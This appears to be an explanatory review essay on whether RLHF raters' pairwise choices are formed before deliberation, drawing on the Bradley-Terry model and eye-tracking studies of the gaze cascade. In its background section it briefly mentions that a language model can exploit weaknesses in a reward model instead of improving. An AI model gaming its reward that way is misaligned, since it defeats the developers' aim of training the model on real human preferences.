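# Whether raters' pairwise preferences are formed before deliberation, and what that means for learning human values from feedback

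## Background: how comparisons become training data, and what "post hoc" could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it mostly on language models, for qualities that have no answer key, such as tone, tact and helpfulness. The people who make these judgments, often paid contractors, are called raters, and each judgment is called a pairwise comparison. The usual mathematical model treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of a stable preference that the rater had before being asked.

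In eye-tracking studies, people's gaze drifts toward the option they will choose before they report a choice, and some take this as a sign that the decision comes first and the reasons later. If raters work that way, RLHF may be capturing their first impressions instead of the considered values its users hope for. But "the decision comes first" can mean several things, some of which would undermine training while others would hardly matter.

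### From a click to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example with no right answer, in which two language models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A rhymes neatly in couplets, while Poem B is looser and has a line about the fish's three-second memory. Developers can run a program or check a sum automatically, but to compare the poems they need someone's preference. Suppose a rater reads both and clicks on B.

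That click becomes one row of data containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In some interfaces, raters also indicate how much better the chosen answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The row doesn't record how long the rater hesitated or why they chose B.

In an influential early version of the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare, and the average query took three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices, treating it as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and trained the agent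 to maximize that reward.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to InstructGPT, a language model that handles many kinds of requests. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the team removed a language model's final layer and trained the model to give each answer a single score, so that the scores predicted the contractors' choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make InstructGPT's answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without such a penalty, the language model can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. A later method, direct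 preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but still relies on the same rule for predicting choices from scores.

That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Because only the difference enters the formula, a reward model's score doesn't measure an absolute amount of quality.

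Training infers scores from raters' clicks. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being picked over B. If the rater picks A, the training step slightly widens the gap between their scores. If the rater picks B, the step narrows the gap, and the change is nearly three times as large because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so even an enormous gap predicts that the rater will pick the higher-scoring option only 95% of the time.

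None of this requires believing that people carry numbers in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, presents the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and warns that human values need not be "literally scalar or logistic". Ouyang and colleagues also qualified their own result, writing that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

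### Three assumptions

A modest reading of the formula still needs something for the scores to approximate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the chain of assumptions behind RLHF, which comes to roughly this:

1. The rater has a preference between the two answers before the question.
2. The comparison task reads that preference out.
3. Whatever is left over is noise, which averages away across many comparisons.

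They treat the first two as matters of degree. The chain holds up reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison that probably meets these conditions. A user asked who the South African president is; one model answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. A rater who knows the answer will pick the second response today and again next month. It is much less clear that anybody has a standing preference between two poems about goldfish.

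The averaging assumption depends on what kind of error raters make. If each of 100 raters has an independent 73% chance of choosing A, the observed share will typically land within about four percentage points of 73%. With 10,000 raters, the typical error shrinks to less than half a point. But if all the raters share the same slight bias toward the longer answer, a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

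The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same score gap and the contractors differed only by chance, that rate would mean that each picked the higher-scored answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether they differed by chance, because contractors with different but settled tastes could produce the same rate.

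### Leaning, commitment and report

A choice takes time, and the dispute about "post hoc" reasons is largely about the order of events within it. Suppose the goldfish rater begins reading at second 0 and likes poem A by second 8. This is a leaning, a tendency toward one option that can still reverse, and at second 15 it reverses toward B. At second 18 she reaches commitment, the moment when the choice becomes final in her mind. At second 19.5 she makes her report by clicking.

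Deliberation here means the weighing a rater does before she commits to a choice, whether or not she is aware of doing it. By this definition, commitment ends deliberation and cannot come before it. But commitment could come before *conscious reasoning*, which is usually what people have in mind when they suspect that a choice preceded the thinking.

The standard account of how a leaning becomes a commitment is evidence accumulation. Somewhat unreliable considerations for each option arrive one after another, and the brain keeps a running balance of them. The leaning is the balance at any moment. Once the balance reaches a threshold for one option, the weighing stops and the person chooses that option. If one option is far better, the balance climbs quickly and the person chooses fast and consistently. If the options are close, the balance wanders, so the choice takes longer and may come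 out differently next time. When people judge moving dots, the considerations come from the screen. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) argues that when people choose a snack, the considerations come from memory and from imagining the outcome, so people build the value of each snack while they decide.

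*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2015) provides direct evidence that leanings can reverse. Two monkeys chose between reaching for two equally rewarded targets while the researchers used neural activity to track which reach each monkey was preparing. In 13% of free choices, the activity first matched one target and then switched to the other before the monkey moved, compared with 2% when only one target was accessible. An early signal can therefore predict most choices correctly even while the choice is still open.

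A stricter test for commitment is that new evidence no longer affects the choice. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied this test to rats that heard clicks from the left and right and had to turn to the side with more. They used the firing of many neurons at once to estimate when the pattern of activity abruptly changed within a trial. Only clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice, and it could come a second or more before the rat moved. The method found such a moment in only about 35% of trials, so it is not yet a general way to time decisions. The study also separates commitment from preparation. Rats often start preparing a movement before the first click because of a bias from earlier trials, but the clicks can still change the outcome.

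People seem to commit silently too. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, observers who had to keep watching a display made up their minds once they had enough evidence, and their brain activity predicted their response more than a second before they entered it. Commitment is not always final, though, so the threshold is partly an idealization. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* describes cases in which evidence that arrived too late for the first decision reversed it after the movement had begun.

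These decisions all took at most a few seconds, so their exact timings will not carry over to someone reading two poems, but the distinctions will. If the goldfish rater commits to B at second 18, a drift in gaze toward B at second 17 accompanies a leaning, and the same drift at second 19 follows a commitment. An eye tracker records the gaze and the click, so a researcher has to infer when the rater committed.

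### Four claims in one phrase

The suggestion that raters choose first and reason "post hoc" runs together four claims:

1. Commitment comes before the report.
2. Commitment comes before conscious reasoning.
3. The rater comes up with the stated reasons after commitment.
4. No preference existed before the question.

Any one of the four can be true while the other three are false. The goldfish rater can illustrate each case if we change the rater's history slightly.

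**Commitment before the report.** The rater has disliked tidy rhymes for years. She reads both poems, consciously notices that the rhymes in A grate on her, decides on B, and then takes a second and a half to move the cursor. When asked why she chose B, she gives her actual reason. This doesn't undermine any of the three assumptions, because the click records her preference accurately, if slightly late. Some delay like this is almost inevitable, since moving a hand takes time.

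This does not by itself show that the choice was unconscious. *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* (Kang, Petzschner and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which five people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, waited for a tone before answering, and then set a clock hand to the moment when they felt they had decided. The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model to the clock settings alone. For four of the five people, the model predicted how often they chose each direction, which would be unlikely if they had made up the times afterward. For these four, the feeling of having decided apparently tracked the commitment itself, even though they reported it later.

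Clock reports have known weaknesses. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* notes that a deceptive sound just after a movement can shift the time people report for their decision to move. It also argues that the reported time probably marks their final decision. If so, brain signals from before that time do not show that the earlier weighing was unconscious.

**Commitment before conscious reasoning.** This time the rater is an editor who long ago worked out a rule against tidy rhymes and has applied it so often that it is now a habit. She picks B on impulse and could change her mind until she presses the button, so she commits to the choice and reports it at the same moment. She first thinks consciously about these two poems afterward. If someone asks about her choice, she mentions the old rule, which did produce it. Her click captured a stable preference that already existed.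 This case may threaten the second assumption, depending on what the developers want to measure. If they want the judgment a rater would endorse after thinking, the editor's habit matches it, but a habit of rewarding confident-sounding answers might not.

**Reasons after commitment.** Suppose she has always liked castles, and poem B has one. She knows this sways her, and she weighs it consciously until she clicks. When the form then asks for a justification, castles seem a silly reason to give, so she writes that B has fresher imagery. Her click reflects her taste accurately, but her explanation doesn't. The second assumption fails here only for developers who train on written critiques, which Lambert lists among the less common alternatives to comparisons. An invented reason can also affect later choices. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people often adopt the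 beliefs and desires they invented to explain an action, and that this may be useful because it turns information implicit in habit or instinct into something they can reason with. A rater who has just written "fresher imagery" may start looking for it in the next pair.

Here the rater has no preference before the question, because she has never thought about poems of this kind. She reads both, notices the line about the three-second memory, and consciously weighs it against the rhythm of A until she clicks. She then truthfully gives that line as her reason, so the reason is not post hoc. Yet the first assumption is false, because she constructed her preference from whatever stood out, and on another day the rhythm might have stood out more. Ghafouri and colleagues think training on such answers can still be defensible, since someone who would choose B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference.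 The averaging assumption is harder to defend. If the task's wording or the screen layout draws every rater's attention to the same feature, collecting more comparisons will only measure that effect more precisely.

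## Recordings of where people look before they choose

When two options are side by side on a screen, a person can look directly at only one at a time, so an eye tracker can follow their attention during a choice without interrupting to ask questions. The idea that people's eyes reveal a decision before they report it comes largely from recordings that researchers at the California Institute of Technology made in the early 2000s.

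### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shimojo, Simion and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Participants looked for as long as they liked and then pressed one of two keys. In the main condition, five people judged 19 pairs. Other volunteers had already rated the faces from 1 to 7, and the researchers paired faces whose average ratings differed by at most a quarter of a point, so the choices were close.

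To combine trials of different lengths, the researchers lined them up at the key press and worked backward. For each thirtieth of a second, they calculated how often people were looking at the face they went on to choose, leaving out moments when they looked at neither. The figure stayed near 50%, the chance level, then climbed to 83% by the key press. The researchers named this rise the gaze cascade. Simion's doctoral thesis, *Orienting and Preference* (2005), which includes the full study, puts the start of the rise at 0.8 to 1.2 seconds before the key press. Trials averaged 3.55 seconds, so the rise took up roughly the last quarter to third of an average trial.

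Four more groups of five people did variations on the task:

| Task | Average time | Gaze toward the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| More attractive face, similar ratings | 3.55 s | Rises to 83%, still climbing at the key press |
| More attractive face, very different ratings | 3.09 s | Smaller rise, still climbing |
| More attractive abstract shape | 3.90 s | Largest rise of all |
| Rounder face | 3.17 s | Smaller rise, levels off |
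| Less attractive face | 4.63 s | Smaller rise, levels off |

The researchers also lined up the trials at the moment the faces appeared. In this analysis, where people looked early on did not indicate which face they would choose, so any preference formed at first glance was not detectable from their gaze.

In another test, nine people judged 20 pairs of faces and judged the same pairs again a day later. They reversed 42 of the 180 choices, or 23.3%. In the reversed trials, the cascade still appeared toward the newly chosen face, so gaze was following the current choice rather than a ranking carried over from the day before.

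That reversal rate could arise if people had a favorite in every pair and picked it about 87% of the time, departing from it at random. It could also arise if they had firm favorites in just over half the pairs and no preference in the rest. Only the first explanation fits the assumption that every comparison is a noisy reading of an existing preference. The researchers had matched the faces for attractiveness, which makes reversals more likely, but some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which makes reversals less likely.

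Shimojo and colleagues explained the cascade as a feedback loop in which people look longer at things they like and come to like things more by looking at them. A slight leaning toward one face attracts more looking, which strengthens the leaning until it crosses a threshold and the person chooses. They argued that the cascade was stronger when the faces were closely matched because gaze contributes more when there is little else to settle the choice. Their evidence that gaze affects the choice came from a separate experiment in which they controlled how long people looked at each face.

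In this account, the drift in gaze is part of deliberation and commitment comes at the end, which is nearly the opposite of "the decision comes first." Simion writes that people usually choose without being aware of the process and that most of their explanations are post hoc, but this is a premise in the thesis's introduction. The gaze experiments collected key presses but no reports of people's reasons or of when they felt they had decided, so they could not test whether the reasons came later.

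### From faces to AI outputs

The basic effect has replicated well. In *The validation of online webcam-based eye-tracking*, Van der Cruyssen, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2023) registered their plans in advance and repeated the face task online with 136 people, using participants' own webcams to track their gaze. In the last tenth of a second before the key press, participants were looking at the chosen face 62% of the time, compared with 83% in the original study. Some of the gap is probably because webcams measure gaze less precisely, and random errors pull the figure toward 50%.

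The gaze recordings closest to RLHF are in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, together with the prompt, and pressed a key to choose the image they preferred, taking 11 seconds on average. Their gaze was split evenly between the images until about one second before the key press, and by the key press they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The image they looked at first did not predict their choice.

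Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless argue that signs of the preference build up throughout the trial. Even without the location of the last fixation, their statistical model could predict 68% of choices from measures such as total looking time and the number of visits to each image. But those totals still include the final second. Participants looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If gaze toward the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, and the person looks at one image or the other throughout, that second alone gives the chosen image a lead of about 0.3 seconds, so the difference in total looking time could arise without any earlier bias.

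The researchers acknowledge that a clue that appears a second before the click is of little use to anyone collecting training data. They found it more useful to measure how often participants looked back and forth between the images. Participants switched 0.38 times per second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times per second when they had high confidence. The cascade, the late drift of gaze toward one image, did not differ significantly with confidence, so it can accompany a near guess as easily as a firm judgment.

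Text is harder to study because people's eyes follow the order in which they read. If the goldfish rater reads poem A on the left and then poem B on the right, she will look at B last whether or not she likes it. In *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, people chose between gambles by inspecting their probabilities and payoffs. Early on, they looked more at the left side because of reading direction, and where they looked differed strongly by eventual choice only in the last third of the decision.

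Researchers have also begun to record where people look when they judge language models' answers. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the gaze of 24 people as they evaluated answers and found that participants read preferred and non-preferred answers differently. The experiment in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) is closer to an ordinary RLHF interface. It shows two answers side by side and samples the user's gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. We can't assume that the timing found with pictures holds for these tasks, because people may spend most of a trial just finding out what the options are.

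### Slowing the choice down

In the original face task, the cascade was so short that people might have already chosen and were just looking at their choice while pressing the key. Simion and Shimojo tried to rule this out in a 2006 study. They hid both faces except for a small "peephole" that followed the participant's gaze. It revealed about one feature at a time, such as an eye or a mouth, so participants had to piece the faces together from memory.

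Seven people chose the more attractive face in each of 30 pairs, taking 35.1 seconds per pair on average. Their gaze began to favor the face they would choose about 7.5 seconds before the key press, and the share of gaze on that face rose to 84%. Four other people chose the rounder face, taking 29.3 seconds per pair on average. Their gaze began to favor the chosen face only about 0.8 seconds before the key press, and its share rose to 75%.

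Seven and a half seconds sounds like well before the decision, but these were very long trials. Dividing the length of the bias by the average length of a trial gives a fairer comparison:

| Task | Bias starts before report | Average trial | Share of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive faces, fully visible | 0.8–1.2 s | 3.55 s | 23–34% |
| Attractive faces, peephole | 7.5 s | 35.1 s | 21% |
| Rounder face, peephole | 0.8 s | 29.3 s | 3% |
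| AI-generated images | About 1 s | 11.0 s | 9% |

So the peephole bias began no earlier than the ordinary one as a share of trial length. These shares are rough because trials varied a lot in length and the studies used different methods to decide when the bias began.

Simion and Shimojo argued that people who had already chosen would have little reason to wait 7.5 seconds before pressing a key. If gaze merely followed the decision, the drift should have begun shortly before the key press. The roundness task supports their argument. It used the same faces and peephole but produced no long drift, so slow viewing alone can't explain the drift.

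The argument is good evidence against early commitment in most trials, but it can't rule it out in some of them. The researchers dated the start of the bias to when average gaze rose above a statistical threshold and stayed there. With 210 trials, that threshold is about 57%. If people had committed in one trial out of seven and looked only at their chosen face, while gaze in the other six was still evenly split, the average would already be 57%. A few people who made up their minds early and kept checking could therefore have made the bias appear to start at 7.5 seconds, even if most commitments came much later.

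The more natural reading is that people were leaning toward one face before they committed to it. As they pieced the faces together, one began to interest them more, and they went back to it more often. That would explain why their gaze drifted toward it for so long before they chose, even if the extra looking didn't make them like it more. Simion also observed a cascade when people chose from memory after the faces had disappeared from the screen, and took this as further evidence that eye movements help the brain reach a preference. But looking at the place where a face used to be gives no new exposure to the face, so the loop of looking and liking can't work there in its simplest form.

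### Liking, or choosing in general?

The feedback loop depends on people coming to like what they look at, so it predicts a stronger cascade when they choose what they like than when they judge something else. Earlier tests reviewed in *Gaze bias during visual preference judgments* (Mitsuda and Glaholt, 2014) gave mixed results. Glaholt and Reingold found almost the same gaze bias when people picked a favorite picture as when they judged how typical or recent a picture was. Nittono and Wada found no difference between tasks when people judged graphic patterns, including for dislike and brightness. But Schotter and colleagues found a larger bias for liking than for disliking or for judging a picture's age.

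Mitsuda and Glaholt then ran their own test, showing 48 male students pairs of faces and pairs of scenes. The students chose the picture they liked more in some blocks and the one they disliked more in others. The gaze bias toward the chosen picture appeared in every condition but was stronger for liking. That difference fits the loop, but the comparison between faces and scenes does not. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to prefer familiar faces but new scenes. If looking at a scene makes it less appealing, the loop should produce a weaker bias for scenes, yet the overall bias was about the same for both.

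Saito, Nouchi and colleagues (2017), in *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive, which was less attractive, which looked more like their own face and which looked less like it. At the key press, younger adults were looking at the chosen face in about 80% of choices of the more attractive face and 81% of choices of the more similar one. The figures fell to 70% and 69% when they chose the less attractive or less similar face. Older adults showed much the same pattern. Since the gap also appeared when people judged resemblance, it may not depend on liking. It seems to depend on whether people are choosing the face with more of a quality or less of it.

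This may be because, as Mitsuda and Glaholt suggest, people asked to pick the face they dislike first find the one they like and then select the other. People also have more practice at picking favorites, which could make those choices easier. Neither explanation accounts for the weak bias that Shimojo and colleagues found when people chose the rounder face, but that comparison is not very secure because each group had only five people.

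The disagreement is partly over how large the bias is in each task. There is much better evidence that it occurs outside preference choices. *The Tell-Tale Look* considers whether gaze shows what people like or what they plan to choose, which can differ when a shopper has practical considerations to weigh. The dislike tasks separate the two. In those tasks, people end up looking more often at the face they like *less*, because they are about to select it. A rater whose instructions favor the duller of two answers would probably show the same pattern. Her gaze before the click would indicate which answer she was going to select, not a truer preference.

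### Signs in the first few looks

A gaze bias in the last second may be related to pressing the key. A bias near the start of a trial would be better evidence of an early leaning, so researchers have also examined people's first dwells. A dwell is an unbroken period of looking at one option before looking at the other.

Schotter and colleagues reported that when people chose the picture they liked, their first dwell on it was longer than their first dwell on the one they rejected. Mitsuda and Glaholt found a similar pattern for liked faces but traced much of it to the order of the dwells. The opening dwell of a trial tends to be short, and people usually finish on the option they choose. In a trial with two dwells, the chosen face therefore tends to come second and get the longer one. In a trial with three dwells, the order is usually chosen, rejected, chosen, so the chosen face gets the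 short opening dwell. In their data, the apparent early preference did reverse between two-dwell and three-dwell trials, and they found no meaningful bias in the opening dwells alone.

*The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* (Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing opening dwells only with opening dwells, and second dwells only with second dwells. In its face experiment, 21 people showed no reliable bias in the opening dwell, but their second dwell was typically about 17% longer if it was on the face they went on to choose. The pattern was similar whether they were choosing the face they preferred or the rounder one. It also appeared when another group judged bottles of wine, but was weaker and not statistically significant for snacks.

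This makes sense, because a person can't prefer one option to another before seeing both. But in some trials the second dwell is also the last, and Onuma and colleagues did not analyze those separately, so some of their effect could come from the end of the decision. The findings on first dwells also conflict. Saito and colleagues found a first-dwell bias when people chose the less attractive face and none when they chose the more attractive one, the reverse of what Schotter and colleagues had reported.

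*Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence of an early leaning. It reanalyzes recordings of where 39 people looked while choosing between snacks. The longer their first look at a snack lasted, the more likely they were to choose that snack, even in trials with three looks, where the first came well before the end. The relationship disappeared in trials with four or five looks. Perhaps an attractive first snack sometimes gives people an early leaning that leads to a quick choice, but the leaning fades when they take longer to decide.

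Glaholt, Wu and Reingold (2009), in *Predicting preference from fixations*, asked people to pick the most attractive of eight faces. During the first four dwells (unbroken looks at one face), the face they would choose received the most looking time in 24% of trials, about twice what the researchers expected by chance. During the last four, that rose to 56%. Yet until about a second before the end, the closest competitor received about as much attention as the chosen face. People had apparently narrowed the choice to two faces and were still comparing them.

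Together, these recordings provide some evidence that people form weak leanings as they compare the options, but no good evidence that they make their choice at the first look.

### Why the curve cannot date the commitment

The cascade rises smoothly only in the average over many trials, because at any instant a person is looking at one face or the other. That average looks like a preference growing steadily stronger, but Zylberberg and colleagues point out that averaging abrupt shifts at different times can produce an equally gradual rise.

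Averaged over many trials, gaze can shift smoothly toward the chosen face even if no single trial contains a gradual change. For example, in 100 trials, people might look equally at both faces until they commit, then turn to their chosen face and stay there. If they have committed in 20 trials one second before the key press, they are looking at the chosen face in those 20 and in half of the other 80, which is 60% of all trials. If they have committed in 40 trials half a second before the key press, the share is 70%. If they have committed and turned their eyes in 66 by the key press, it is 83%.

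In another 100 hypothetical trials, nobody commits until they press the key. Everyone's leaning strengthens during the last second, so the chance of looking at the eventual choice rises from 60% to 70% to 83%. The resulting curve is identical, even though gaze followed a commitment in the first case and here accompanied a leaning that could still have reversed.

Lining up the trials at the key press adds another complication, because a decision tends to end just after a run of evidence for one side. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until either heads or tails is ten ahead. The last two tosses always match the winner, and the toss before those does so 75% of the time, but the first toss does so only 55% of the time. Lining up the games at the final toss therefore makes the coin seem to develop a strong preference, even though it was fair throughout and either side could still have won before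 that toss.

The same thing can happen with gaze. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* explains that if people take in evidence faster for the option they are looking at, a run of looks at one face makes the decision more likely to end there. Mullett and Stewart (2016), in *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice*, simulated such decisions and found the late bias even when attention moved at random. They concluded that the bias is not evidence of a feedback loop. It isn't evidence of an early commitment either, since in these simulations the looking comes before the choice is settled.

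## Experiments that control where people look

A recording of people looking at an option and then choosing it can't show that the looking influenced the choice. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* that if people chose items by reaching for them, a camera would record a "hand cascade" toward the chosen item just before each choice, yet nobody would conclude that reaching made people like it. To test whether gaze influences choice, researchers have to pick one option at random, get people to look at it more or to answer while looking at it, and count how often they choose it.

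Researchers choose the target at random, so in about half the trials it is the option the person would have chosen anyway. If people had settled every choice in advance, they would pick the target about 50% of the time, however the researchers directed their gaze. A rate reliably above 50% means that at least some choices were still open when the manipulation took effect.

### Showing one face for longer

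Shimojo and colleagues ran a test of this kind alongside their recordings of the gaze cascade. As Simion describes it, the computer paired faces that the same participant had rated almost equally. The two faces alternated on the screen, one for 900 milliseconds on one side and the other for 300 milliseconds on the opposite side, so participants had to keep shifting their gaze. After six rounds, they had seen one face for 5.4 seconds and the other for 1.8. They then chose the face they found more attractive.

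The researchers varied the number of rounds, the positions of the faces and the question, using a separate group of 10 to 15 people each time:

| Version | Chose the longer-shown face |
|---|---|
| Left and right, 2 rounds | 51.2% |
| Left and right, 6 rounds | 59.0% |
| Left and right, 12 rounds | 59.2% |
| Top and bottom, 6 rounds | 60.2% |
| Both faces in the center, 6 rounds | 45.8% |
| Left and right, eyes kept on the center, 6 rounds | 49.8% |
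| Left and right, choosing the rounder face, 6 rounds | 51.8% |

Only the three figures near 60% were reliably above chance. In the two versions where participants kept their eyes still, they saw the faces for just as long but did not prefer the one shown longer. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that turning toward a face, not just seeing it, makes people like it more.

That conclusion is based on small groups, and a Japanese re-test did not support it. 田根 and 道又 (Tane and Michimata) repeated the procedure with 39 people and photographs of hairstyle models in *注視時間の偏りが選好判断に与える影響* (2012). Participants chose the longer-shown face 52.8% of the time, and nearly all the effect came from men judging women's faces. In a second experiment, participants chose the longer-shown face 54.0% of the time when both faces appeared in the center and only 47.2% when they had to shift their gaze, the reverse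 of the original pattern.

Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, cite an increase of about 10% in choices of foods that people viewed three times as much as the alternative. They also cite two experiments with art photographs, one that found a 5% bias and another that found none.

Extra attention may change a choice by changing what people see. Pleskac and colleagues tested this with 61 people. A red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on one side to draw their eyes there, and just afterward two flickering fields of dots appeared. One group treated the dots as winnings and chose the field they wanted to bet on. The other group judged which field had more dots on average. The fields averaged between 110 and 150 dots. Moving the red dot to the other side shifted the point at which people chose both fields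 equally often by 11 dots for bets and by 8 for judgments of number. Much of the effect on bets could therefore have come from the cued field looking fuller. The three-dot difference between the two shifts is the evidence that attention also made the field seem more valuable.

### Choosing the moment to ask

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues let participants look wherever they liked but controlled when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable." The computer had secretly picked one answer as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for a total of at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers disappeared and the participant had to choose. If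 this hadn't happened within three seconds, the participant was prompted to choose anyway.

Twenty people chose the target in 58.2% of the trials in which their gaze triggered the prompt. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 21 people who could also answer early, the figure was 55.4%. No one reported noticing that the prompt depended on their gaze. The answer they were looking at when the prompt came predicted their choice better than how long they had looked at each answer.

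Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, compare the prompt to a waiter who arrives while a diner is torn between chicken and veal, though she has given up veal on moral grounds. If she is looking at the veal when he asks, she may order it, even though she might have gone back to the chicken a second or two later.

The prompt shows that the timing of a question can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that where people look can change it. If the diner's leaning shifts back and forth and her eyes follow it, a waiter who waits until she is looking at the veal will tend to ask when she is leaning toward veal, even if her gaze has no influence on her choice. Whether or not her gaze has any influence, she had not yet committed to a dish when he asked.

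Pärnamets and colleagues say their findings fit theories in which moral reasoning is mostly post hoc. But their experiments did not ask participants to justify their answers, so they can't show when participants formed their reasons. If anything, an answer that depends on when the question is asked is evidence against an early commitment.

### The missing trials

The 58.2% and 55.4% figures exclude trials in which the three seconds ran out. These were 15.8% of trials in the first experiment and 9.9% in the second. Newell and Le Pelley objected in 2018 that excluding them could by itself create the effect.

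In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, people have firm opinions and look mostly at the answer they favor. In 50 trials they favor the target, so they look at it long enough to trigger the prompt. In the other 50 they favor the alternative, and in 20 of those they barely glance at the target, so time runs out. Dropping those 20 leaves 80 trials, and people choose the target in 50 of them, or 62.5%, even though the prompt didn't change any of their choices.

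When Pärnamets and colleagues counted every trial, their figures fell to 53.8% and 53.3%, still above chance. Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version and found an effect for some perceptual judgments, but the effect for moral questions disappeared once they included the timed-out trials.

Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer views on those questions than the original participants did. They tested different wordings on other students and kept 36 moral questions on which no more than 60% gave the same answer. This is an imperfect way to find questions that leave people undecided, because an even split can also come from two groups with firm, opposing views.

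Their 56 participants chose the target 62.7% of the time when timed-out trials were excluded and 52.3% when they were included. The remaining effect was statistically significant in a simple test, but not in a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and between questions. On yes-or-no filler questions, which the researchers had not selected for an even split, the target's share was 65.7% excluding timed-out trials and 49% including them, so the apparent effect on these questions came entirely from leaving trials out.

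Falandays and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated decisions in which the option a person wasn't looking at counted for half as much. The prompt raised the target's share to 56.1% of all trials when the options were equally good, but only to 52.0% when one was much better. Excluding the timed-out trials changed these figures to 79.7% and 89.0%, so the effect wrongly appeared larger when one option was much better.

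They also describe an experiment by Ghaffari and Fiedler that did not require excluding any trials. The two answers to each question appeared and disappeared in a sequence that imitated where an earlier participant had looked. On moral questions, new participants chose the same answer as the earlier participant 53% of the time. On questions that set self-interest against helping others, the sequence had no effect.

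### What the last look is worth

An early interruption is hard to interpret when the answers are text. Someone who has looked at an answer for only a quarter of a second may not have finished reading it, and may choose the other answer simply because she knows what it says. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, reduced this problem by using options that people could take in almost at a glance. Each option was a number inside a ring, showing how many points could be won. A fully colored ring meant a sure win, and a half-colored ring meant a 50% chance of winning the points and otherwise getting nothing.

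They reasoned that once people with fixed preferences have taken in both options, the timing of the prompt should not change their choice. Someone who firmly prefers a sure $100 to a 50% chance of $250 should give the same answer whenever they are asked.

The researchers tested 217 students, 62 in one experiment and 155 in another, and excluded nine who often chose clearly worse options, leaving 208 for analysis. They used the same 750 and 250 millisecond rule and three-second limit as Pärnamets and colleagues, but kept every trial in the analysis. They measured how much the prompt changed the value participants placed on a gamble, rather than how often participants chose the target.

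The researchers used a staircase, a series of offers that adjusts to each answer, to find a sure amount and a gamble that each participant found equally attractive. A participant might first choose between a sure 60 points and a 50% chance of 120. If she took the sure points, the next offer was a sure 50 or a 50% chance of 130. If she took the gamble, the sure amount went up and the prize went down. The steps shrank from 10 points to 1 over 36 trials, so the offers closed in on the pair. Each participant completed one staircase with the sure option as the target and another with the gamble as the target.

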